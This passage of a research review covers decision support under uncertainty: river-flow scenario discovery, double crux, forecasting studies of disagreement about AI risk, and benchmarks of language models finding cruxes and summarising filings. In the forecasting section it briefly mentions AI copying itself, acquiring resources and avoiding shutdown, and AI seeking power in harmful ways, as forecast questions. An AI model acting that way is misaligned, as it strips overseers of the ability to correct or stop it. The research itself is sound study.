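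Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, come closer to that question. In their interviews, experts found scenarios from traditional qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for working out the scope of a problem. They thought scenarios from simulations contained more relevant information and were more useful for choosing between options. The study recorded the experts' opinions about usefulness but did not measure how well they decided. Lempert is an author of both this study and the fishery experiment.

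Older evidence is thin. Phadnis et al. (2017) searched for experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. Two tested its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios reduced framing bias (being swayed by the wording of a choice), and participants rated their own decisions as better.

### Choices the analysts make

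Scenario discovery can find failures only among the futures that analysts simulate. The Bureau of Reclamation describes how it chose 400 sequences of river flow in *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026). It took 200 from three existing collections, then used an algorithm to add sequences that differed as much as possible from those already chosen. Before sampling one collection of 5,600, it removed 996 very wet sequences because it doubted that such high flows were realistic.

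That may have been sensible, but the bureau ranks plans by the percentage of futures in which they meet a goal, and this percentage depends on which futures the bureau includes. Outsiders disagreed about whether the bureau had been cautious enough. In comments published by Audubon (2026), a coalition of conservation groups welcomed the draft for no longer assuming that the river would soon recover. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reports that other experts thought the flow estimates still allowed for too little future scarcity.

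The bureau's main reply is that a statement such as "this plan fails in a ten-year drought drier than 11.9 million acre-feet a year" doesn't depend on any one forecast of flows being correct. This reply is strong but incomplete. The bureau chose each threshold so that about 90% of the simulated futures on the safe side of it were successes, so a different set of futures could move it somewhat. Density has the same limitation. The middle box in the town's table has a density of 81%, which equals the town's chance of running short when both sources supply at most 4 units only if all the futures in the box are equally likely.

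Someone also has to decide what counts as failure. If the town could manage on 6 units instead of 7, it would run short in 10 futures instead of 15, and the density of the middle box would fall from 81% to 63%. In the Inland Empire study, the water agency set the threshold itself. For each resource, Reclamation held three to six meetings with outside experts to define its goals. It also built a public website where people can set their own goals and test their own plans. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 plans. The website makes the thresholds easier to challenge, although whose goals should count is a political question.

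The failures may also have a shape that no box fits. "The river and canal together supply less than 7 units" describes all 15 of the town's failures and nothing else, but PRIM can't find this rule by cutting the two inputs separately. Analysts can solve this by giving PRIM the total as a new input. Parker and colleagues tested such combined inputs and found that people liked the gain in accuracy and simplicity, mainly when the inputs being combined were similar in concept. For example, adding river water to canal water makes sense to most people, unlike adding rainfall to interest rates.

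PRIM can also fit patterns that arose by chance, and a series of cuts that each look best can lead to a poor box. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), a set of conference slides from the DMDU Society, describes both weaknesses and suggests running PRIM separately on every small combination of the important inputs, then merging the results. This is practical with nine inputs, which have only 84 combinations of three, but a thousand inputs have more than 166 million.

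Testing one input at a time, as Reclamation did, avoids this search but could miss combinations like the one in the Inland Empire. It may miss little on the Colorado, where a ten-year average already combines many years of flow. But Lempert's slides show that an earlier study of the same river used the average flow over fifty years together with the driest eight-year period.

### Slow adoption, and proposals for AI policy

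In the RAND paper *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert argues that predictions can undermine trust in experts when surprises are certain. He recommends that experts use several models, expect to learn as they go, and work out robust solutions with the people affected.

Governments have been slow to follow this advice. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, catalogued 16 software tools and 28 guides, games and other resources. They found many introductions but few technical instructions, a bias toward water problems, and persistent difficulty in scaling the tools up. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on simulations populated by language-model agents, partly attributes low adoption to earlier tools that often did not match how experts reason.

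These methods seem well suited to AI policy because experts disagree about both the probabilities and the models. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an online essay, argues for using them there. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 forum post, proposes software that would generate tens of thousands of futures, including a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, so that think tanks could use PRIM to find where their policies fail. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

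The post also identifies some practical problems. A plan that adapts to warning signs needs those signs to appear early, but governments and companies may keep them secret until it is too late to prepare. Think tanks that build on the same model may all overlook the same danger, whereas those that plan separately are more likely to make different mistakes. The model would also be much harder to build than Reclamation's, which can draw on more than a century of river records.

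## Expert exercises that look for the questions behind a disagreement

Scenario discovery needs a model that analysts can run thousands of times. No such model exists for many disputes, including most about the future of AI, so researchers have to ask people directly what would change their minds.

### Double crux, step by step

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches double crux as a five-step routine. Suppose two of the health authority's advisers, Ruth and Omar, disagree about the new treatment.

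1. They find the disagreement. Ruth wants to adopt the treatment and Omar doesn't.
2. They make it concrete. "Is the treatment any good?" becomes "Should our hospitals offer it from January?"
3. Each lists their own cruxes, and then they compare lists. Ruth would change her mind if patients relapsed within a year, or if nurses couldn't give the drug safely. Omar would change his if patients stayed well for a year, or if the price halved. Relapse is on both lists, so it is the double crux.
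4. They imagine the answer. Omar pictures records showing that patients stayed well, and asks himself whether he would still want to refuse.
5. They repeat the process on the double crux until they reach something they can look up, such as how many of the trial's patients returned to hospital.

CFAR counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone knows the answer, because Ruth and Omar now agree about what the decision depends on. The fourth step is meant to catch reasons that sound important but wouldn't change anyone's mind. The handbook version of *Double Crux* is labeled "Preliminary/tentative".

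### Many small reasons

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, objected that informed people rarely have a crux on a difficult subject. Lewis doubts that God exists, partly because evil exists. If someone persuaded him that this argument fails, he would expect to remain fairly sceptical, because he has other reasons. A believer who accepted the argument might likewise keep believing. Their views resemble the vote of 60 findings to 41, where no single finding is pivotal. Double cruxes are rarer still. If a third of people have a crux on some topic, two opponents chosen at random both have one only a ninth of the time, and the two cruxes must also match.

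He also thought that people should worry when they find a crux. Experts usually agree on which considerations matter and disagree about how much weight each deserves. Two people who agree that everything depends on one point may both have given it too much weight.

Lewis proposed a way to check whether the cruxes people name are really cruxes. If a belief cannot be true unless its crux is, nobody should be more confident of the belief than of the crux. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise is bad, but only 60% sure that it would cause a recession, is inconsistent if they call the recession their crux. Lewis offered to bet, at five to one, that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would fail this test.

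The test is slightly too strict, because people can give up a belief without thinking it impossible. Suppose someone thinks a recession is 60% likely, and is certain that the tax rise is bad if it causes one but only 45% sure that it is bad otherwise. The recession is a crux, since without it they would no longer think the rise bad. They are still 78% sure overall that the rise is bad (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.45). The most sure they could consistently be is just under 80%, so the person at 90% still fails the test.

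Sabien replied that CFAR had taught the method to several hundred people. In his experience, many beliefs have one reason behind them that far outweighs the rest, even when the person who holds the belief could list twenty. CFAR also had ratings from 124 people who had practised in pairs for about 20 minutes at its workshops, and 49% of them said they had found a double crux. That is more than Lewis's argument would suggest, but the participants chose their own topics and judged their own success. Those who found a double crux rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10, and the others rated it at 7.56. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from something other than finding a double crux, as Lewis thought.

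In one workshop, instructors taught half the group double crux and discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong. Sabien reported that the double-crux half resolved disagreements noticeably better afterwards. But only that half had learned to turn a dispute into specific predictions, and this step alone may explain the difference.

Another instructor gave the best reply, pointing out that many reasons can depend on one unstated assumption. Someone may believe that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared because of textbooks, school experiments and trust in science. Those reasons all become irrelevant if they are standing on the Moon. The authority's three good trials have the same weakness if one team ran them all. A machine looking for cruxes should therefore test its findings and also search for assumptions they share.

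Lewis preferred the way he had seen good philosophers argue. Each person names the considerations that weigh most with them. They rank these by how much they disagree about each one and how easily discussion could change their views on it, then work down the list, moving on when a topic stops being productive. No single consideration has to be decisive. This resembles ranking questions by their value of information, which forecasting researchers have since tried to quantify.

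### Two months of argument about AI

In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) estimated the risk of various threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. They had four months to discuss it and an incentive to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

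Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough, so the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. For this study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mainly safety researchers. They found the concerned group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

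The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and used four questions for forecasts that took about an hour each.

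The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer to this and some related questions.

| Question | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
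| AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three cited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring, rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

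The size of the disagreement depends on the question. The final forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of more than 150, but the groups nearly agree on severe harm within a thousand years. The researchers chose the 2100 question, which divides people sharply, and everyone then looked for its cruxes. One sceptic argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy as a 25% chance. If that is right, everyone spent two months on a difference that should not affect policy.

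### Scoring a crux

To score a crux, the researchers needed each person's probability of catastrophe, their probability that the answer to the crux would be yes, and their probability of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. The score is the share of the person's uncertainty about catastrophe that the answer would remove on average. Write U for catastrophe and C for a yes to the crux. For consistent forecasts, the formula in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* comes to:

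H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

score = [ H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U|C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U|not C)) ] / H(P(U))

H measures uncertainty in bits. An irrelevant question scores 0%, and one that settled the matter would score 100%.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that a question resolves yes at 20%. A yes would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Their uncertainty is 0.811 bits now, and would be 0.335 after a yes and 0.878 after a no. The expected uncertainty after the answer is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 bits, so the answer removes about 0.042 bits on average, or 5% of the uncertainty. At least half of the people in each group had a question that scored at least 5 to 10% on this measure.

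Because the score is an average, an event that would matter a great deal but almost certainly won't happen scores close to zero. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and did not look for them, though a decision-maker may still want to know what they are.

The score also measures changes in belief, not in decisions. The report that would move the health authority's estimate from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.4 would score 13%, although it is worth nothing to the authority.

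### Why the gap would barely close

The researchers also calculated how much the answer to each question could be expected to narrow the gap between opponents. One of the best questions was whether, by 2030, METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

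This average can hide large effects. Suppose the concerned participant at 25% is paired with a sceptic at 1%, who would move to 3.37% after a yes and 0.41% after a no. (Rosenberg and colleagues use these figures too, in a separate example.) The gap between them is now 24 points. A yes would cut it to 2.8 points and a no would widen it to 29.3. If both put the chance of a yes at 20%, the expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, or 24 points again. The measure therefore shows no expected reduction in the disagreement, even though a yes would almost end it.

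The same thing happens whenever two consistent people agree on how likely a yes is, unless some answer would reverse which of them is more worried, in which case the expected gap grows. A question can be expected to bring people closer only if they expect different answers. Short-term questions about AI often fail this condition. In the 2022 tournament, the two sides disagreed about extinction but often agreed about the next few years. Superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. (AI systems reached that standard in 2025.)

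The groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, meaning whether developers can make AI pursue the goals they intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not a strong crux for either group. A machine briefing both groups would need a separate list of questions for each, and settling the questions on one list would often not change the other group's views.

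### Questions from interviews

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters separately, for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named a plausible event that would change this estimate significantly. They gave a new estimate assuming the event had happened, and usually went on to a later event in the same chain. The resulting diagram of events and probabilities is a conditional tree. The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

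The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for judging the outcome. For example, AI would count as having "disempowered" people by 2030 if it caused an asset freeze that affected at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how the answer would change their view of extinction risk.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, though the difference was not statistically significant. The popular questions were a weak comparison, because people on forecasting sites mostly choose questions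 that interest them for their own sake.

All the scores were low. The best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.3%. The next scored 3.6%, and the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

Scores this low may partly reflect inconsistent forecasts, which the formula in *The promise of conditional forecasting* counts as information by design. In its example, someone first puts the main event at 10%, but their answers about a related question imply 13%. If they would say 13% whether that question resolved yes or no, the question is irrelevant, but it would still score 1.4%, five times as much as the best popular question. People who make quick forecasts about tiny probabilities are likely to be inconsistent, so researchers should correct for this before ranking questions.

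How many cruxes someone has can also depend on the concepts they think in. *The promise of conditional forecasting* imagines Arjun, who thinks in terms of "institutional competence", and Bernice, who judges a government's effectiveness separately in each crisis. Arjun would learn nearly the same thing from a question about either of two crises, while Bernice needs both answers. A brief for Arjun could therefore be shorter than one for Bernice, even if they face the same decision with the same evidence. The article suggests that each make forecasts using the other's tree, to help show whether they disagree about the facts or about how to divide up the problem.

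The interview method takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models for some of it, and the CruxBench test from Dai and colleagues measures how well these models find cruxes.

### Whether the answers would move anyone

A conditional forecast is a prediction about one's own future opinion. It is good evidence of where people think they differ, but they may react quite differently than they predicted when they learn the answer. Neither study could check this, because most of the near-term questions resolve in 2030.

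Even the direction of the change can be hard to predict. The experts in the conditional-trees study thought extinction more likely if AI systems took away people's money or freedoms on a large scale. Concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, many of whom also took part in the conditional-trees study, thought a series of escalating AI disasters would make catastrophe less likely, mostly because society would respond. The contrast may arise because the events are different, but it could also be chance, because so few people made each forecast (four to six experts per question in the conditional-trees study).

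Some of the disagreement may not depend on any particular event. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but it doesn't identify what that evidence would be.

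*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had completed adversarial collaborations, which asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that the studies had clarified when each side's theory holds. The scientists rarely abandoned their original theory. The health authority could learn more from a simpler record, because it has to adopt the treatment or refuse it, while scientists can always refine a theory. Ruth and Omar could write down now what they would recommend if patients relapse and if they don't, then compare this with what they recommend when the hospital figures come in.

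## Tests of whether language models can find what a decision hinges on

Ruth and Omar can't tell whether they named their real cruxes until the hospital figures come in. Researchers can test a language model sooner by asking it about events that happened after its training ended, or by running it many times on one problem and seeing where its answers differ.

### Questions that move a market

For CruxBench, Dai and colleagues took 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a rough probability. They gave eight models up to ten news articles on each question and asked each model for one crux whose answer would become public within a window of up to 30 days. Another model then searched the news for the answer and when it became public. A crux scores well if the average price in the 24 hours after its answer became public differs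 greatly from the average in the 24 hours before.

Like Rosenberg and colleagues, they want to know how much uncertainty about the main event the answer removes on average, but they measure it in bits rather than as a share. That average depends on where the price would go after a yes and after a no, and each question gets only one answer. Dai and colleagues therefore score the move that happened, from a probability of p before the answer to p′ after it, with a formula called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

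score = p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

Averaged over the possible answers, this score equals the average reduction in uncertainty. For example, one report is equally likely to move the health authority's estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 or to 0.4. The rise scores 0.132 bits and the fall 0.117, so the average is 0.125. Scoring each answer by the drop in uncertainty gives the same average, but the rise then scores 0.249 bits and the fall zero, because 0.4 is exactly as uncertain as 0.6.

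In October 2025 thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, and people bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect by mid-November. When police arrested two suspects, the bettors' probability of a return rose from about 24% to about 43%, so the question scored 0.135 bits. (Subtracting the uncertainty after the arrests from the uncertainty before them would have given about −0.19 bits, because the arrests moved the probability closer to 50%.) DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed almost the same question but required both an arrest and a formal charge. The charges came four days after the arrests, when the probability had already moved, so its question scored 0.002 bits.

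The low score makes sense for someone who follows the news every hour. But someone who reads one briefing a month would learn at least as much from DeepSeek's question, because a suspect charged under the question's terms has also been arrested.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a crux whose answer arrived at a random time. The price moved by an average of 2.7 percentage points around the answers to its cruxes, compared with 1.9 points at random times. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, but the other five models did not. Picking the largest price move in each window with hindsight would score 0.129, but no model could be expected to reach that score, since some of the largest moves are noise or complete surprises.

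More capable models found better cruxes. The scores correlated at 0.90 with an index of more than 50 benchmarks compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The ranking of individual models is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 0.009 to 0.023, and its low end equals the average for the lowest-scoring model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Dai and colleagues subtract uncertainties instead, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks fourth and GPT-5.4 sixth, although both formulas estimate the same quantity.

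They also had three other models forecast the main questions, with and without a crux and its eventual answer. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes and their answers, the average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. (Always forecasting 50% would give 0.25.) Given one event that happened and one that did not, the forecasters rated the first as more likely 73% of the time, up from 69%. But they saw answers that only became available later, so the test shows that the answers were useful and leaves open whether a list of unanswered cruxes would help anyone decide today.

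A crux can also score well because of news that its answer doesn't capture. One market was on whether NewJeans, a South Korean pop group in a dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. Llama-3.3-70B's crux was whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. They announced their return, the price jumped, and the crux scored 0.50 bits. But the answer would also have been yes if they had announced a breakup, so it would be useless to write only that they made a statement in a brief.

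Other cruxes probably score too low. About 64% of them resolved to no because nothing had happened by the deadline. If the police go a month without an arrest, the chance of recovering the jewels may fall a little every day, but the score includes only the change around the last day.

An appendix to the paper compares the cruxes' answers with whether the main event happened. Across all eight models, the answer was yes for 32.4% of cruxes when the main event happened and for 29.5% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the three best models the difference was 11 to 12 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant for any of them. The comparison may be too harsh, because it treats every yes as a sign that the main event will happen. For some cruxes a yes is a sign that it won't, so their results cancel out those of the others.

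### Cruxes named in advance

Market prices can't show what a model's own recommendation depends on. Reber and colleagues tested whether a model can name in advance the questions on which its repeated forecasts will disagree.

For each basketball game, the model read three scouting reports on each team and listed the cruxes it expected. It also wrote nine forecasts, one for each pairing of a report on one team with a report on the other. The researchers then had the model compare every pair of forecasts and list the factual questions on which the two disagreed. They did the same with 15 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, using up to 30 forecasts per question, each with its own web searches.

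To compare the predicted cruxes with the ones they found, the researchers drew 25 from each list, pooled them, and used software to group those about the same fact. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. Even two equally good lists would overlap by less than 100%, because a crux that is alone in its group can't be shared. For a baseline, the researchers therefore kept the same groups, shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from, and measured the overlap again.

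| Forecasts | Where the cruxes came from | Overlap | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball | Read off one finished forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus | Named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus | Read off one finished forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes that models named in advance matched the ones in their forecasts much less often than expected by chance, in 55 of the 59 games and for 13 of the 15 Metaculus questions. For example, before the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive, but one of the actual disagreements was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on 7 March.

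Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came much closer to the baseline. In basketball, they still covered only 28.6% of the cruxes found by comparing many forecasts, below the shuffled baseline of 37.8%. On Metaculus, cruxes from a single forecast did about as well as a random sample of the full list. Reber and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions require comparing many answers.

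When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes in basketball, the overlap stayed at about 17%. The gap shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell. This suggests that the gap was not just due to vaguer predictions. On Metaculus, a simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the model predicting the cruxes had not seen the web pages that the forecasts used.

The two lists may also be useful for different things. Whether Iowa State forced 23 turnovers on 7 March is on record, so a machine should look it up and correct whichever forecast is wrong, without involving the reader. But nobody can look up whether free throws will decide a future game. About 91% of the basketball cruxes found by comparing forecasts state a specific value, such as a number of steals, so a machine may be able to check many of them. The health authority would need to hear about a dispute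 over recoveries in the main trial only if the machine couldn't settle it.

The comparison counts every crux equally, so it doesn't show whether the cruxes that models failed to predict would have changed a forecast. Reber and colleagues suggest weighting cruxes by their value of information but have not yet done so. They also say it would take a study with people to find out whether these cruxes help people forecast better.

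### Counting the cruxes

In a typical game, the first two forecasts contained 4 distinct cruxes and all nine contained 28, an increase of about 3.4 per extra forecast. At that rate, a hundred forecasts would contain about 340. On Metaculus, the count appeared to level off at about 5 as the number of forecasts rose to 12.

These counts suggest that some decisions have a short list of cruxes however much a machine writes about them, while others have a list that keeps growing. But the two sets of forecasts can't show what causes the difference, because they came from different models and covered different subjects. Two basketball forecasts could also disagree just because one scouting report left out a fact that another included.

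The counts also depend heavily on the software. From the same basketball forecasts, one model extracted 160 cruxes per game and another extracted 59, before any grouping. The grouping is unreliable too. On Metaculus, some selections from the 12 forecasts gave more distinct cruxes than all 12 together, which would be impossible if the software counted real disagreements correctly. For two of the 15 questions, the same method put 49 of the 50 pooled cruxes into one group.

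More importantly, nobody checked which of the 28 cruxes would change a decision. In 30 of the 59 games, all nine forecasts picked the same winner despite their disagreements, so someone who only had to pick a winner might need none of the cruxes from those games. Researchers would have to rerun the forecast with each disagreement settled one way and then the other, and count only the cruxes that change the pick.

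### Newer models

Newer models now outperform the ones used in both studies, but they seem to have no published CruxBench scores. The benchmark's past questions can't test these newer models fairly, because the models may have learned the outcomes in training. Dai and colleagues say the same method would work on questions whose outcomes are still unknown.

Bots have improved quickly at ordinary forecasting. In a series of contests on Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters beat the best bots by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

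To find a crux, a model has to estimate how likely the main event would be after each possible answer to another question. These conditional forecasts are harder than ordinary ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on them, and expected to have better measurements in a few months. The low CruxBench scores may therefore be out of date, but a model that is good at ordinary forecasts is not necessarily good at finding cruxes.

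### When a machine should ask

Sometimes only the person making the decision knows what it hinges on. Suppose the machine estimates a 0.4 chance that the treatment works, but hasn't been told whether the authority would lose 50 or 100 if it failed. If the two losses are equally likely, adopting is worth 10 or minus 20, an average of minus 5, so without asking, the machine should recommend keeping the old treatment. If it asks, half the time the answer will be 50 and it can recommend adopting, for a gain of 10. Asking is therefore worth 5 on average. If the estimate were 0.8, adopting would be right with either loss, so asking would be worth nothing.

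*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into agents based on language models. The agent estimates the probability of each thing the user might want. For each question on a list, it predicts the possible answers and calculates how much an answer would improve its action on average, then subtracts a fixed penalty for bothering the user. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value.

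The common alternative is to keep asking questions until the model's confidence passes a threshold, regardless of what is at stake. In one comparison, each question reduced the payoff by 0.05, while a correct animal guess added 1 and a correct medical diagnosis added 10. In the medical case, the new agent kept asking for several rounds after the threshold rule had stopped.

The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and cost, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each setting. The table shows results for one model on a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis.

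| Cost per question | Score of the new method | Score of the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When asking carried a penalty of 0.20, the best rival strategy was to ask nothing, and the model did worse than that. An agent with accurate probabilities would do at least as well on average as one that asked nothing, because it would ask only when it expected to gain. The loss therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less accurate for diagnosis than for animals, which is worrying because diagnosis had the higher stakes.

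The agent also looks only one question ahead, so it would never ask for the authority's two trial reports, which are valuable only together.

The experiments drew questions from a prepared list and treated every question as equally burdensome. But people probably find the tenth question more annoying than the first, and some questions intrude on their privacy. Dong and colleagues think users should always be able to decline to answer.

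### Summaries that change the decision

A simple test of a brief is whether someone who reads it reaches the same decision as someone who reads everything. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, ran this test with language models as the readers. They used 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large American companies and 297 transcripts of investor calls. A model summarised each document in about 4% of its length, keeping the facts it judged most important. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the outlook for the company's shares was good, neutral or bad.

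The summary changed the verdict for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Most of these changes came from the summaries, but some came from inconsistency, since a model that read the same original again changed its verdict on 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls.

The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons that put them in context. This context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. For filings whose summaries had changed the verdict, adding the missing context restored the original verdict in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of other omitted facts restored it in only 16 to 19%.

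A headline and its caveat are complements, meaning that each is more useful to a reader who has the other. Knowing that the patients were unusually young is of little use to a health authority that doesn't know how many of them recovered. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, who found that language models' summaries of scientific studies often leave out such caveats.

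Asking the model to keep whatever a reader needs to interpret each point reduced the rate of changed verdicts on filings from 31.5% to 21.2% without making the summaries longer. On the calls, where the ordinary summaries had kept more of the context, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. The researchers also had an agent compare summaries from two models, check their differences against the original, and choose the better one. This lowered the rate to about 20% for both kinds of document, though the gain over asking for context was not statistically significant.

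In a smaller test, Lee and colleagues varied the length of the summaries from 5 to 40 bullet points. Longer summaries shifted the reader's probabilities less, but verdicts still changed much more often than when the reader reread the original. Even a 40-point summary can therefore leave out what the decision depends on.

The verdict also depends on which model writes the summary. When four models summarised the same document, two models' summaries led to different verdicts about a quarter of the time. Some models' summaries made companies look better than the original documents did, while others made them look worse. An authority that used one model for all its briefs might never notice this bias.

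A changed verdict may be a better one, because the verdict on the full text may be wrong. Lee and colleagues found some evidence of this in a commercial product that predicts share returns. Its accuracy, measured by how well its predictions ranked companies by their actual returns, was about an eighth lower with ordinary summaries than with the full documents, but 8.3% higher with the checked summaries. Losing information could never help an ideal reader, so the improvement is a sign that the product doesn't use long documents well.

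These summaries were meant to cover what was important in a document, not just the facts that would change the verdict. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) comes closer by having models write a focused summary for a known question and a general one for a reader whose questions are still unknown. On hidden questions, a reader did 3.9 percentage points better with GPT-6.1 Sol's focused summaries than with Qwen3.8 Flash's, and 3.3 points better with its general ones. GPT-6.1 Sol also used more of the permitted length, so the gain may not come entirely from better choices about what to keep.

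The commercial product has a safeguard that the health authority could copy. If a summary changes the verdict the model reached from the original, the system sends the document to the checking agent. If the discrepancy remains, it keeps the original. The authority's machine could decide once from the full evidence and once from its own brief, and send the brief only if the two decisions agree. This would catch many omissions, but it assumes that the authority's staff read a brief the way a language model does. Lee and colleagues did not test their summaries on human analysts.

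## Controlled experiments on explanations and decision quality

Researchers test whether an explanation improves people's decisions by giving it to a randomly chosen group, withholding it from another, and comparing how often each group is right.

In most of these experiments, an AI model predicts one thing, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and people get an explanation of that prediction. A brief drawn from thousands of findings is more ambitious, but its basic purpose is also to tell people something they would otherwise have missed.

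### What an explanation adds to a prediction

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and people did with the AI's help. Many of the experiments compared several groups, so together they produced 370 effect sizes, or separate comparisons. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe these as 370 studies.

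Explanations made no significant difference in that analysis. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) seems to contradict this, reporting a clear gain from AI support that includes explanations. A larger follow-up of 33 studies, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), reports a similar gain. The table shows what each analysis compared.

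| Comparison | Analysis | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People with AI and explanations, against people alone | Haag, 2026 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
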